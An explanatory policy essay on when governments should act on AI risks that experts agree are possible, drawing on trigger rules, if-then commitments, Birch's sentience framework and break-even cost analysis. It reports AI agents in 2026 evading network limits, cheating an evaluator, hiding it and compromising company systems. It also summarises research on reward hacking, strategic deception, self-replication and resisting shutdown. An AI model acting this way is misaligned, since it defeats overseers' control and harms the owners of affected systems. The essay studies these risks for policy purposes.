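# Acting on AI Risks Once Even Skeptics Agree They Are Possible

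## Acting on an agreed possibility: the rule and its parts

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether advanced systems will gain the power to cause catastrophes, and about whether people will stay in control of them. Governments and companies may have to make decisions about such systems before the experts agree. One proposal is that they act once experts agree that a danger is a live possibility, rather than waiting for agreement that it is real. A hypothesis is a live possibility if there is enough evidence for it that ignoring it in a decision would be irresponsible, whether or not it is probable. Skeptics, meaning informed experts who think the hypothesis is probably false, can still agree that it is a live possibility, and the proposal depends on their doing so.

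### The dangers in dispute

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could enable mass harm. For example, a chatbot might coach someone with no training in biology through laboratory work on a deadly pathogen, as a human expert would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, reports that several developers put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

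An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin, and the researchers could not see the difference during training.

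Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its developer does not own, so that switching off the original no longer stops it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, describes related events in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. People did stop the activity, but the panel warns that this does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents.

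Experts disagree about how likely the severe outcomes are. Some of the experts Bengio and colleagues cite find even human extinction plausible. Others find it implausible because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Much of the disagreement is about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. Nobody can observe these things yet, so more discussion among the same experts may not settle the disagreement.

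### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the same survey, called the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, may adopt useless or harmful measures, and a bad measure can become entrenched. Waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, and if capabilities leap suddenly, it may be too late for mitigation.

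The dilemma is worse because evidence often arrives late. AI abilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the effects. Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Law is slow too. A commentary in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes a hypothetical legislature that begins work only when a danger sign appears and then needs another 24 months. In July 2026 the UN panel said that good AI policy depends on evidence, but that the chance to act may have passed once that evidence is clear, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

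### The precautionary principle

Governments faced this problem decades earlier in environmental law. They adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), whose Principle 15 is the best-known statement of the precautionary principle. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Article 3.3 of the UN climate convention, from the same year, applies nearly the same wording to climate change.

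Under Principle 15, a government facing a serious threat can no longer justify delay just by saying that it is not yet certain. But the principle does not settle how much evidence is enough. Almost every fear, well-founded or fanciful, falls somewhere between no evidence and full certainty. Someone must first decide that a "threat" exists, and the principle does not specify who decides or by what standard. The condition that measures be cost-effective makes this gap harder to ignore, because a government can hardly judge whether a measure is worth its cost without some idea of how likely the damage is, and that likelihood is what is in dispute.

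### Agreement on truth and agreement on possibility

One way to fill the gap is to ask experts a different question. Suppose ten experts study the hypothesis that, before 2030, some AI agent will keep itself running for a month despite its developer's efforts to shut it down. Four think it is true and put its probability between 60 and 90 percent, while six think it is false and put it between 3 and 20 percent. A government that waits for experts to agree that the hypothesis is true has nothing to act on, because they are split four to six.

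The same ten experts are then asked whether the government could responsibly plan as though the hypothesis were false, and all ten say no. One of the six skeptics expects monitoring to catch the agent but knows of tests in which monitoring failed. Another expects progress to slow down but would not risk a country's safety on that forecast. The ten have reached agreement on possibility, which means that experts, including those who think a hypothesis is false, agree that it cannot responsibly be dismissed. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a form of this meta-consensus.

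Either kind of agreement can change while the other stays the same. All ten experts might think the hypothesis false and still agree on possibility, much as engineers who expect a bridge to hold may all refuse to send a train across before an inspection. If instead one of the six skeptics put the chance at one in a million and called any planning for it a waste of money, the experts would still be split four to six on truth but would no longer agree on possibility.

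The ten experts who agree that the risk is possible share a judgment about how to treat the hypothesis, based partly on the evidence and partly on what is at stake if the skeptics are wrong. They have reached this agreement without averaging their probabilities or changing their minds. They may still disagree about how to respond, such as whether to require more tests, restrict sales or halt development.

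The UN panel's position on the 2026 incident is close to this. In its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will stay controllable. Members with quite different outlooks can accept this position. The day after the announcement, several UN experts warned against apocalyptic talk, as AFP reported in *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). One of them, the panel member and Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, wanted investment in the science and thought "investing in fear" would be of little help. The panel did not say whether all 40 members would go further and agree that the hypothesis obliges governments to do something now.

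### The five parts of a trigger rule

Agreement on possibility does nothing by itself. To have an effect it needs a trigger rule, a rule fixed in advance that says which finding, by whom, sets off which measure. Such a rule has five parts:

1. a stated hypothesis, exact enough that people can tell what would count for or against it;
2. the people who judge it;
3. a bar, which is the standard of evidence or probability that the hypothesis must reach to count as a live possibility;
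4. a measure, which someone must carry out once the judges find that the hypothesis has reached the bar;
5. an exit condition, which is a finding, also fixed in advance, that ends or relaxes the measure.

Here is an invented rule with all five parts. The hypothesis is that a model on sale to the public can coach a novice through making a biological weapon. Twelve scientists judge it, and at least four of them must have publicly doubted it before their appointment. The bar is met if ten of the twelve find the evidence too strong to dismiss. Companies selling such models must then verify the identity of anyone who seeks detailed laboratory help. The duty ends when ten of the twelve find that controls on the sale of synthetic DNA have made the coaching useless to an attacker.

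Every number in that rule is open to argument. It helps to have that argument before the evidence comes in, because nobody yet knows whose product the finding will affect, and because no one will have to start from nothing when it arrives.

If any part is missing, the rule fails in a particular way. The importance of the hypothesis is easy to underrate. The UN panel defines loss of control as people having no reliable way to direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The agents of summer 2026 arguably came close to meeting the panel's definition for a time, but they did not meet the stricter one because people stopped them. If the rule had said only "loss of control", the judges would have had to argue about what the term meant during the incident.

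Without named judges, a company or ministry that dislikes the finding can always find an expert to contradict it. Without a bar, the rule has the same gap as Principle 15. Without a measure, the rule leads to a statement of concern and then a new political fight over the response. Without an exit condition, a precaution that people accepted because the evidence was unsettled can stay in place after the uncertainty is resolved, which gives skeptics a good reason to refuse agreement.

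### If-then commitments

AI policy already has a form of trigger, the if-then commitment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or even further development until it has them. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), having worked on it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

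Karnofsky's main example is advice on weapons. He calls the capability that sets off the commitment a tripwire. In this example, the tripwire involves a malicious person who has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from extracting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them.

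Karnofsky's proposal contains most of a trigger rule. The hypothesis is that a model has the tripwire capability, and evaluators at the company, ideally with outside auditors, judge whether it does. The bar is how sure they must be, which is separate from the 10 percent figure for how dangerous the capability must be. Karnofsky does not ask for proof. Because the usual tests are easier than real weapons work, they mainly show when a model is still far from the tripwire, so he suggests that developers keep a buffer by acting when tests indicate that a model is near it. He doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out the capability.

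The exit condition is the weakest part. A developer can resume once its safeguards are ready, but the example includes no finding that would justify removing the safeguards later. Karnofsky discusses an "escape clause", under which a company may stop complying if a rival outside the system is close to building more capable models. Because this clause depends on what competitors are doing, it could end the precaution when the danger had not shrunk.

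If-then commitments are attractive because their supporters can disagree about whether major risks are imminent, as long as they agree on what a developer would have to do if a certain situation arose. Someone who thinks the triggering capability will arrive next year will expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect little beyond the cost of testing. Karnofsky thinks these commitments suit risks that people can prevent in advance but are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. In 2024 they were voluntary company policies, and he did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities for long.

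### Who wants to act on what

Some people favor acting before the danger is certain. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, called for action now in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026. Two months earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence makes policymakers systematically neglect certain risks. They also collect statements from people who want the risk demonstrated first. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, a 2024 state bill on the safety of advanced models, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm. The investor Martin Casado would keep to existing regulation until people understand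 what risk AI adds to that of older computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is meaningless to put a probability on the risk from human-level AI. Governor Gavin Newsom is harder to place because he vetoed SB 1047 and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence, but Transformer also quotes him as unwilling to wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a middle position and starts from the evidence dilemma. Karnofsky also takes a middle position, proposing that people prepare the response now and add the heavier restrictions only if a test result shows they are needed.

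## What counts as a live possibility

If a bare possibility were enough, every fear would count, because people can hardly ever prove that a danger is impossible. But a government that required proof would usually have to wait for the harm itself. The most detailed attempt to set a standard between these extremes comes from a dispute about which beings can suffer. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) summarizes a framework from Birch's 2024 book that covers invertebrate animals, fetuses, people who do not respond after a brain injury, lab-grown brain tissue and AI systems. Scientists disagree about which of these are sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain.

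### Birch's bar for sentience

Birch sets aside the question of whether a being is sentient and asks whether it is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither. A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence about it meets two conditions:

- (a) it implies a realistic possibility of sentience, one that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the being;
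- (b) it is rich enough for people to work out what could harm the being's welfare, and to design and assess precautions.

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of Birch's book and two others, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) read clause (b) as a practical condition. For example, they say an omnipotent God would not be a sentience candidate because we have little idea what could threaten God's welfare.

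Experiments on hermit crabs provide the kind of evidence that bears on clause (a). A crab that gets electric shocks in its shell trades off the voltage against the quality of the shell. Birch takes this as a sign that the crab somehow represents the value of what it would lose by leaving. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position, plausibly without any consciousness. Birch does not need to fully rebut this objection, because he treats no single experiment as decisive and wants only enough evidence to make sentience a realistic possibility.

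But he does want some positive evidence. Failing to rule sentience out is not enough for him, because theories of sentience are so immature that this standard would exclude nothing. It makes more sense where tests can rule a danger out. An AI company may be able to show that a weak model gives useless laboratory advice, but nobody can yet show that a snail has no feelings.

Birch puts snails in his lower category, investigation priorities, along with spiders, insect larvae and nematode worms. These animals fall short of being candidates, but further research could plausibly change that, and people are already affecting them in ways that might call for precautions if it did. The right response is to collect evidence urgently. The difference between the categories can be small. Birch counts adult insects as candidates because they have a brain structure called the central complex, but not larvae,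 because theirs is not fully developed. He grants that another panel of experts could easily decide differently.

Birch uses a "zone of reasonable disagreement" to decide which theories deserve a hearing. The zone is a range of scientific and ethical views that policymakers should take seriously even though they conflict. On sentience, it runs from theories that require brain mechanisms found only in primates to theories on which an insect's brain could be enough. Birch proposes a meta-consensus in which scientists who disagree about which theory is right can still agree on which ones to take seriously.

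Birch deliberately attaches only a modest duty to sentience candidacy. People whose decisions put a candidate at risk are negligent if they never consider precautions, but they may consider them and conclude that none is worthwhile. Birch would have panels of citizens judge whether a precaution is worthwhile, using separate tests of proportionality. Someone who doubts that crabs feel pain can therefore accept that they are candidates without agreeing to a ban on boiling them alive. If candidacy led straight to a ban, the same person would have good reason to dispute the finding. A trigger rule sets off a measure without a fresh debate, so if its bar is as low as Birch's, the measure should be light, such as a compulsory review or a round of testing.

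### The same test for an AI hazard

Suppose the hypothesis is that an AI agent sold to the public could copy itself to outside computers and keep running after its developer tries to shut it down. Clause (a), almost unchanged, defines a live possibility. Clause (b) would also require the evidence to show how the harm could happen, in enough detail for people to design measures against it and judge whether they work.

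Clause (b) causes problems when applied to AI. It would exempt the hazards that people understand least, and a developer could keep a hazard below the bar by not studying it. The clause makes sense for animals, because a guess at what might help a worm could easily do nothing for it. For AI, clause (a) alone should determine whether a hazard is a live possibility, and clause (b) should guide the choice of response. If researchers can describe how an agent would copy itself, a government can require specific safeguards, such as limits on the agent's access to outside computers. If they cannot, it can require tests and incident reports. Birch's lower category is still useful when a hazard fails clause (a) today, feasible tests could soon move it above the bar, and companies are already releasing the systems in question.

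Findings about AI also go out of date faster than findings about animals. A crab in 2030 will be much the same as a crab in 2020, but an AI model's successor may have abilities that the model lacked a year earlier. A finding about AI therefore needs a date and a description of the systems it covers, and a reassuring finding goes out of date faster than an alarming one. Birch expects reasonable disagreement about sentience to go on indefinitely, but disagreement about whether an AI agent can escape its developer's control could end within hours if one escaped.

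The moral starting point is easier for AI risks than for the cases Birch considers. He starts from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, which he finds in every reasonable ethical outlook, and must then extend it to beings that may feel nothing. Nobody doubts that the people an AI catastrophe would hurt can suffer. However, people would also bear most of the burden of the precautions.

### Objections to the bar

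Farhan Lakhany, a philosopher at San José State University, argues in *Walking the Tightrope* (2026) that Birch's framework cannot both guide action and stay neutral between theories of consciousness. His example is biopsychism, the view that every living organism is conscious, which makes the evidence Birch wants about brains and behavior irrelevant. If Birch keeps a broad standard, all life qualifies and the standard cannot guide action. If he requires scientific evidence, he excludes plants and single-celled organisms, but makes the kind of theoretical commitment he built the framework to avoid.

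Lakhany thinks Birch's book puts biopsychism inside its zone of reasonable disagreement, while Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think the book puts it outside, as speculation. On either reading, Birch would not base policy on biopsychism for now. His answer to biopsychists is that the bar applies only to decisions, so a person can think that plants are conscious, admit that the evidence is still speculative, and accept a rule that ignores plants until better evidence arrives.

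The same dilemma arises in AI. Some researchers expect capable agents to resist shutdown because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Their argument rests on theory, and they may think that experiments on today's weaker models reveal little about it. A bar that admits only experiments would exclude their argument, but one that admits any coherent argument would let in far too much. Lakhany is right that neither choice is neutral. A trigger rule can still work if its drafters say openly what counts as evidence and people on both sides accept that choice for the purpose of the decision. If they don't accept it, they will continue their disagreement about AI by arguing over what counts as evidence.

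Birch's meta-consensus may not exist either. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that he claims its support and then discusses reputable theorists who reject what it is supposed to contain. Daniel West's commentary on Birch's précis is titled *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus* (2026). As a friendly amendment that would not require a meta-consensus, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that a species might qualify if more than 20 percent of academics in the relevant fields put the chance of its sentience above 20 percent. Someone would still have to decide which fields are relevant and who belongs to them.

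Of the ten experts who disagreed about an agent that resists shutdown, four put the probability at 60 percent or more. That places 40 percent of the group above the threshold, so the hypothesis would qualify even if all six skeptics called any planning a waste of money. If all ten instead put the probability at 10 percent, nobody would be above the threshold and the hypothesis would fail, although every one of them might refuse to dismiss a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Counting experts this way is a workable fallback when there is no agreement on what is possible, but for AI the 20 percent figures would have to fall as the stakes rise.

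Another objection is that caution alone does not determine which mistake to avoid. If there is some evidence that fish feel pain, people who most fear hurting fish will restrict fishing, while those who most fear harming the livelihoods and liberty of fishers will wait for stronger evidence. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong see no reason why the first kind of caution should always win. Tomasz Zuradzki, in *The varieties of precaution* (2026), similarly asks Birch to justify, for each domain, the priority he gives to avoiding missed sentience. With AI, likewise, fear of losing control supports restrictions, while fear of government overreach or of delayed medical advances supports waiting. If meeting the bar only starts a review, reviewers can still weigh both kinds of fear, whereas an automatic ban puts the fear of losing control first.

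John Adenitire, a legal scholar at Queen Mary University of London, has the opposite worry. In *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026), he warns that seeking consensus among very different outlooks may leave animals with only minimal protection. He prefers to start from rights, though he concedes that people are less likely to adopt that approach. An AI panel that needs every skeptic's consent has the same weakness, because its most dismissive member sets the standard.

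### Equally good stories

Some claims about danger should be rejected before anyone weighs the evidence. Critics of nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small devices, used to warn that self-replicating machines might replace the human race. Enthusiasts answered that tiny devices in the bloodstream might eradicate major diseases. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls these mere possibility arguments. Each concludes that people should, or should not, take an action merely because it can lead to some result.

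Such arguments are sometimes good. If a visitor to an arms factory points a newly made pistol at his own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, he should listen to a bystander who warns that it might be loaded, even though neither of them has any reason to think it is. But anyone can invent such arguments without limit. Almost any action, or doing nothing, could set off a chain of conflicts that ends in war.

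Hansson proposes two tests. One is the test of alternative effects, which involves looking for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. Finding one defeats the original argument. For example, someone might oppose nanotechnology because armies could attack with insect-sized flying robots. But armies could also use the robots to gather intelligence, which might prevent wars. The critic can reply that terrorists could attack with them, and the defender that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson does not say which side wins, but he values the test because it makes both sides examine their assumptions.

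The test of alternative causes is to check whether the feared result is just as plausible without the action. One fear was that nanotechnology would create a "nano divide" between people who had it and people who did not. Any useful new technology could do that, so the fear is no reason to single out nanotechnology. Hopes can fail this test too. Nanotechnology might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology.

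Both tests work on AI. Advanced AI might help someone start a pandemic, but it might equally provide the vaccine that stops one. As bare possibilities the two cancel out, so the first alone does not show that nobody should develop advanced AI. Once developers' own tests cannot rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, the danger is no longer a bare possibility, and the hope for a vaccine needs evidence of its own to offset it. The argument is also stronger when its conclusion is narrower. If the proposal is only to verify the identity of people who ask for detailed laboratory help, most of the medical benefit remains, and the possibility of a vaccine is hardly a reason to reject it.

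The fear that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries has the same weakness as the nano divide argument. The fear that an AI agent will act to prevent its own shutdown does better on Hansson's second test, because drugs and engines do not do this. That does not make it likely, because the tests only remove bad arguments. The strength of the remaining arguments still has to be assessed.

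### Grading the evidence for loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades the experimental evidence for one of the main AI hazards. It focuses on systems that resist correction and seek power, and leaves out gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions until oversight stops working.

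From earlier writing on how control might fail, they extracted eight properties that would make a system harder to control. They then chose 19 studies, all from 2024 or 2025, preferring work that was influential and explicitly relevant. Some studies bear on more than one property, which gave them 25 pairs of a study and a property. Three of the authors rated each pair on three kinds of validity:

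- construct validity: whether the experiment measures the property at all, or something else such as memorized answers;
- content validity: whether it covers the whole property or only a slice of it;
- external validity: whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

A majority vote set each score at "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the three scores determined the verdict on the study. A single "insufficient" made the verdict speculative. Otherwise, two or three "reasonable" scores made it highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study had found evidence against the property. Any other combination made it weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

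The verdicts on the studies determine the verdict on each property. A property is highly plausible if at least one study supports that verdict and no study gives even weak evidence against it. It is weakly plausible if the best evidence is weak and mostly favors the property. The same rules, reversed, apply to implausibility. A property is speculative if all its studies are speculative, or if studies of similar strength conflict.

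Autonomous replication is the easiest property to follow through these steps, because only two studies bear on it. Pan and colleagues reported that AI systems could copy themselves without human help, although they did not demonstrate the whole process. All three raters chose "reasonable" for the study's construct validity and "caution" for its external validity. On content validity, two chose "caution" and one chose "insufficient", so the score was "caution". With one "reasonable" and two "caution" scores, the study makes replication weakly plausible.

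Black and colleagues tested models on the separate tasks that replication requires and found that they fell short. Two raters called the study's construct validity reasonable and one chose caution. The other votes were the same as for Pan and colleagues, so this study makes replication weakly implausible. With one study on each side, the verdict on replication is speculative.

One more vote could have raised replication from speculative to weakly plausible. If a second rater had judged the content validity of Black and colleagues' study insufficient, that study would have dropped to speculative, and no usable study would have contradicted Pan and colleagues' findings. "Speculative" here means that two usable studies conflict, while elsewhere it means that a study is too flawed to rely on. A regulator would be wrong to read it as "safe to ignore."

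The table gives Uuk and colleagues' results for all eight properties. The last two columns show what the verdict could have been with stricter or more generous raters.

| Property | Studies | Verdict | Strict raters | Generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
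| Goal misgeneralization (learning an unintended goal that fits the training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion (changing people's minds) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards behavior) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
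| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs to reach a goal) | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Situational awareness is the only property with a negative verdict. The strongest of all the studies, by Phuong and colleagues, found that models failed tests of it, and two weaker studies agreed. Two others found some awareness, which kept the verdict from being highly implausible. But they could not show whether the models understood their situation or had memorized similar material. Situational awareness is also the only property whose verdict could change from negative to positive depending on the raters. The verdict on strategic deception is the most stable because several independent experiments support it.

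Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They did not calculate that verdict from the eight properties, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine. A skeptic can object that the verdict reflects the highest grade any property reached. Uuk and colleagues describe the properties as necessary contributors to loss of control, and if all of them really are necessary, the least supported one should matter most.

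The scale also pushes verdicts toward the middle, because mostly cautious scores produce a "weakly" verdict and the raters chose caution 78.7 percent of the time. All three raters agreed on 60 percent of the 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on all but one of the rest. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Having so many ratings in the middle category lowers kappa, and a measure designed for such lopsided ratings gave 0.67.

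The choice of studies also matters, since striking positive results attract more attention than null results. The authors note that even a sample skewed in this way yielded only weak support. This strengthens their claim that the evidence is weak, but it should worry anyone who cites the same verdict to show that loss of control meets a threshold.

The evidence is also old, since the assessment covers models available up to mid-2025 and the search for studies ended that August. It leaves out the OpenAI incident of summer 2026. Its negative verdict on situational awareness fits poorly with the later finding by Bengio and colleagues that models had become better at telling tests from real use. Uuk and colleagues warn that what is only weakly plausible for the assessed models may be more plausible for more capable ones.

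### Plausible and probable

Uuk and colleagues judge plausibility by how good the evidence is and which way it points, and they give no probabilities, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely". In one of the studies of reward hacking, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on, and some went on to rewrite the code that determined their own reward. They did so less than 1 percent of the time in the final test, but further training did not get rid of the behavior. Better experiments could make it highly plausible that models do this without making the behavior more common.

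Some risk analysts instead treat plausibility as a mixture of likelihood and judgments about the knowledge behind it. Hansson was wary of such mixtures because comparing arguments by their plausibility could bring probabilities in "through the backdoor". His first test avoids this because it also applies when nobody can tell which of two outcomes is more plausible. In a trigger rule, a grade of the evidence can help judges decide whether a hypothesis deserves a response, but a ministry deciding how much to spend needs a probability, because it cannot multiply "weakly plausible" by a number of deaths.

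Whether a "weakly plausible" risk counts as a live possibility depends on what response that status would trigger. Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in better evaluation, along with independent assessments and incident reporting, rather than dismissal or short-term alarm. In the terms adapted from Birch, they think the evidence satisfies clause (a), because ignoring the hazard would be irresponsible. The evidence does less well on clause (b), because experiments in artificial settings are a poor guide to which safeguards would work in real use.

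No study earned a "reasonable" score for external validity, and responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to hold every kind of risk to the same standard of evidence. Skeptics can fairly reply that this lowers the standard for the hazards with the least evidence. A lower standard is easier to defend when meeting it triggers a duty to report incidents than when it triggers a halt to development.

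## When a small probability justifies acting now

Under some simplifying assumptions, a government can calculate how probable a danger must be before a given measure is worth its cost.

### The break-even probability

Suppose experts accept a hypothesis as a live possibility, and a government can adopt a measure against the danger now or wait for decisive evidence. Five quantities determine which is cheaper:

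- p, the probability that the hypothesis is true;
- L, the loss if it is true and nobody does anything;
- C, the cost of the measure;
- m, the share of the loss that the measure averts;
- d, the chance, if the hypothesis is true, that the harm comes before the decisive evidence.

A government that acts now pays C whether or not the hypothesis is true. If it is true, the government also suffers the part of the loss that the measure does not avert. Its expected cost is

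C + p(1 − m)L.

A government that waits pays nothing if the hypothesis is false. If it is true, then with chance d the harm comes first and the government suffers the whole loss. Otherwise the evidence comes first, and the government adopts the measure in time, paying C and suffering the remainder of the loss. The expected cost of waiting is

p[dL + (1 − d)(C + (1 − m)L)].

Acting now is cheaper when the first expression is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

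p > C / (d·m·L + (1 − d)·C).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The term d·m·L, multiplied by p, is the avoidable harm expected from waiting for better evidence before acting. The term (1 − d)·C is included because the government still pays for the measure after waiting if the danger is real and the evidence arrives in time.

In an invented example, the danger would cause $100 billion of damage, the measure would avert 40 percent of it, and the harm has a 50 percent chance of arriving before the evidence, so d·m·L is $20 billion. A testing program that costs $200 million breaks even at a probability of 0.2 / (20 + 0.1), or about 1 percent. A pause in development that costs $20 billion breaks even at 20 / (20 + 10), or about 67 percent. A measure that costs more than the $40 billion it could avert is never worth taking, because its break-even probability is above 100 percent.

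The ten experts who disagreed about an agent that resists shutdown gave probabilities from 3 to 90 percent. If they accept the other figures, all ten should support the testing program, since even the lowest estimate is above 1 percent. The six skeptics should oppose the pause, and so should a believer who puts the chance at 60 percent. Agreeing that the claim is possible is therefore enough to justify the cheap testing program, but justifying the pause takes something close to agreement that the claim is true. This assumes the experts' percentages are reliable, which is a separate question.

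### What changes the answer

The table shows how the two break-even probabilities move when one figure changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | $200 million program | $20 billion pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 67% |
| Harm seldom comes before the evidence (d = 0.1) | 4.8% | 91% |
| Harm usually comes before the evidence (d = 0.9) | 0.6% | 53% |
| Measure averts only a tenth of the loss (m = 0.1) | 3.9% | Never worthwhile |
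| Loss is $1 trillion | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Loss is $10 trillion | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Half the cost is recoverable if the hypothesis proves false | 0.5% | 50% |

The size of the loss matters most. For a loss of $10 trillion, the pause breaks even at a probability of 1 percent, the same as the testing program does for a loss of $100 billion, and all ten experts' estimates would be above that. Two people who agree about the probability can therefore disagree about a pause because one is thinking of an expensive cyberattack and the other of the collapse of a country.

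When the loss is unknown, the formula should use the average possible loss, not the most likely one. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, warns about this problem with pollution, which may do barely noticeable damage up to some unknown tipping point and catastrophic damage beyond it. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would most likely cost $10 billion but has one chance in ten of spreading and costing $910 billion. The average is $100 billion, so the program still breaks even at a probability of 1 percent. An analyst who used the most likely loss would instead get a break-even probability of 9.5 percent and would reject the pause at any probability.

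The formula is also risk neutral, so a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people do not think this way about disasters, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. A government that shares their attitude should usually act at a lower probability than the formula gives.

The formula also assumes that the later evidence will be perfect. If it would wrongly confirm one false hypothesis in five, the break-even probability for the pause falls from 67 to about 62 percent, because a government that waits may impose a needless pause anyway. Evidence that misses real dangers has the same effect as a higher d. Both errors weaken the case for waiting. The formula further assumes that a measure works equally well and costs the same whenever the government adopts it. Companies may by then depend on the systems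 it restricts, making it more expensive, which would be a reason to act early. Engineers could also have found a better version by then, which would be a reason to wait.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting has a value of its own when a decision is hard to undo and more information is coming. Economists call this quasi-option value, or often just option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked it out for the destruction of natural areas, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

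The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual of cost-benefit analysis, explains the concept with the example of a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming. The payoffs of 320, 140 and 60 used here come from the chapter, while the even odds and the value of 200 for clearing the forest now are added. Preserving the forest for good yields 320 if its plants and wildlife turn out to be very valuable and 60 if they do not. That averages 190, so clearing it now looks better. But the government can also wait a few years to find out how valuable the forest is. If it proves valuable, the government keeps it and gets 320. If not, the government clears it then and gets 140. Waiting averages 230, which is 30 more than the best choice the government could commit to today, and that 30 is the quasi-option value.

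The break-even formula already accounts for the option to pause later. A government that had to choose between pausing now and never pausing should pause when p exceeds C / (m·L), or 50 percent in the example. Being able to decide later raises that threshold to 67 percent. At a probability of 60 percent, never acting costs $60 billion on average, pausing now costs $56 billion, and waiting costs $54 billion, so pausing now is better than never pausing but worse than waiting.

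Both sides of the AI dispute can appeal to option value. A company cannot take back a model's weights once others have copied them, which favors waiting to publish them until tests are complete. But a pause can also have irreversible effects, since a startup may close or a patient may die before a delayed drug arrives. Pindyck describes the same conflict in environmental policy. Unrecoverable spending on pollution controls biases ordinary cost-benefit analysis toward acting early, while lasting environmental damage biases it toward waiting.

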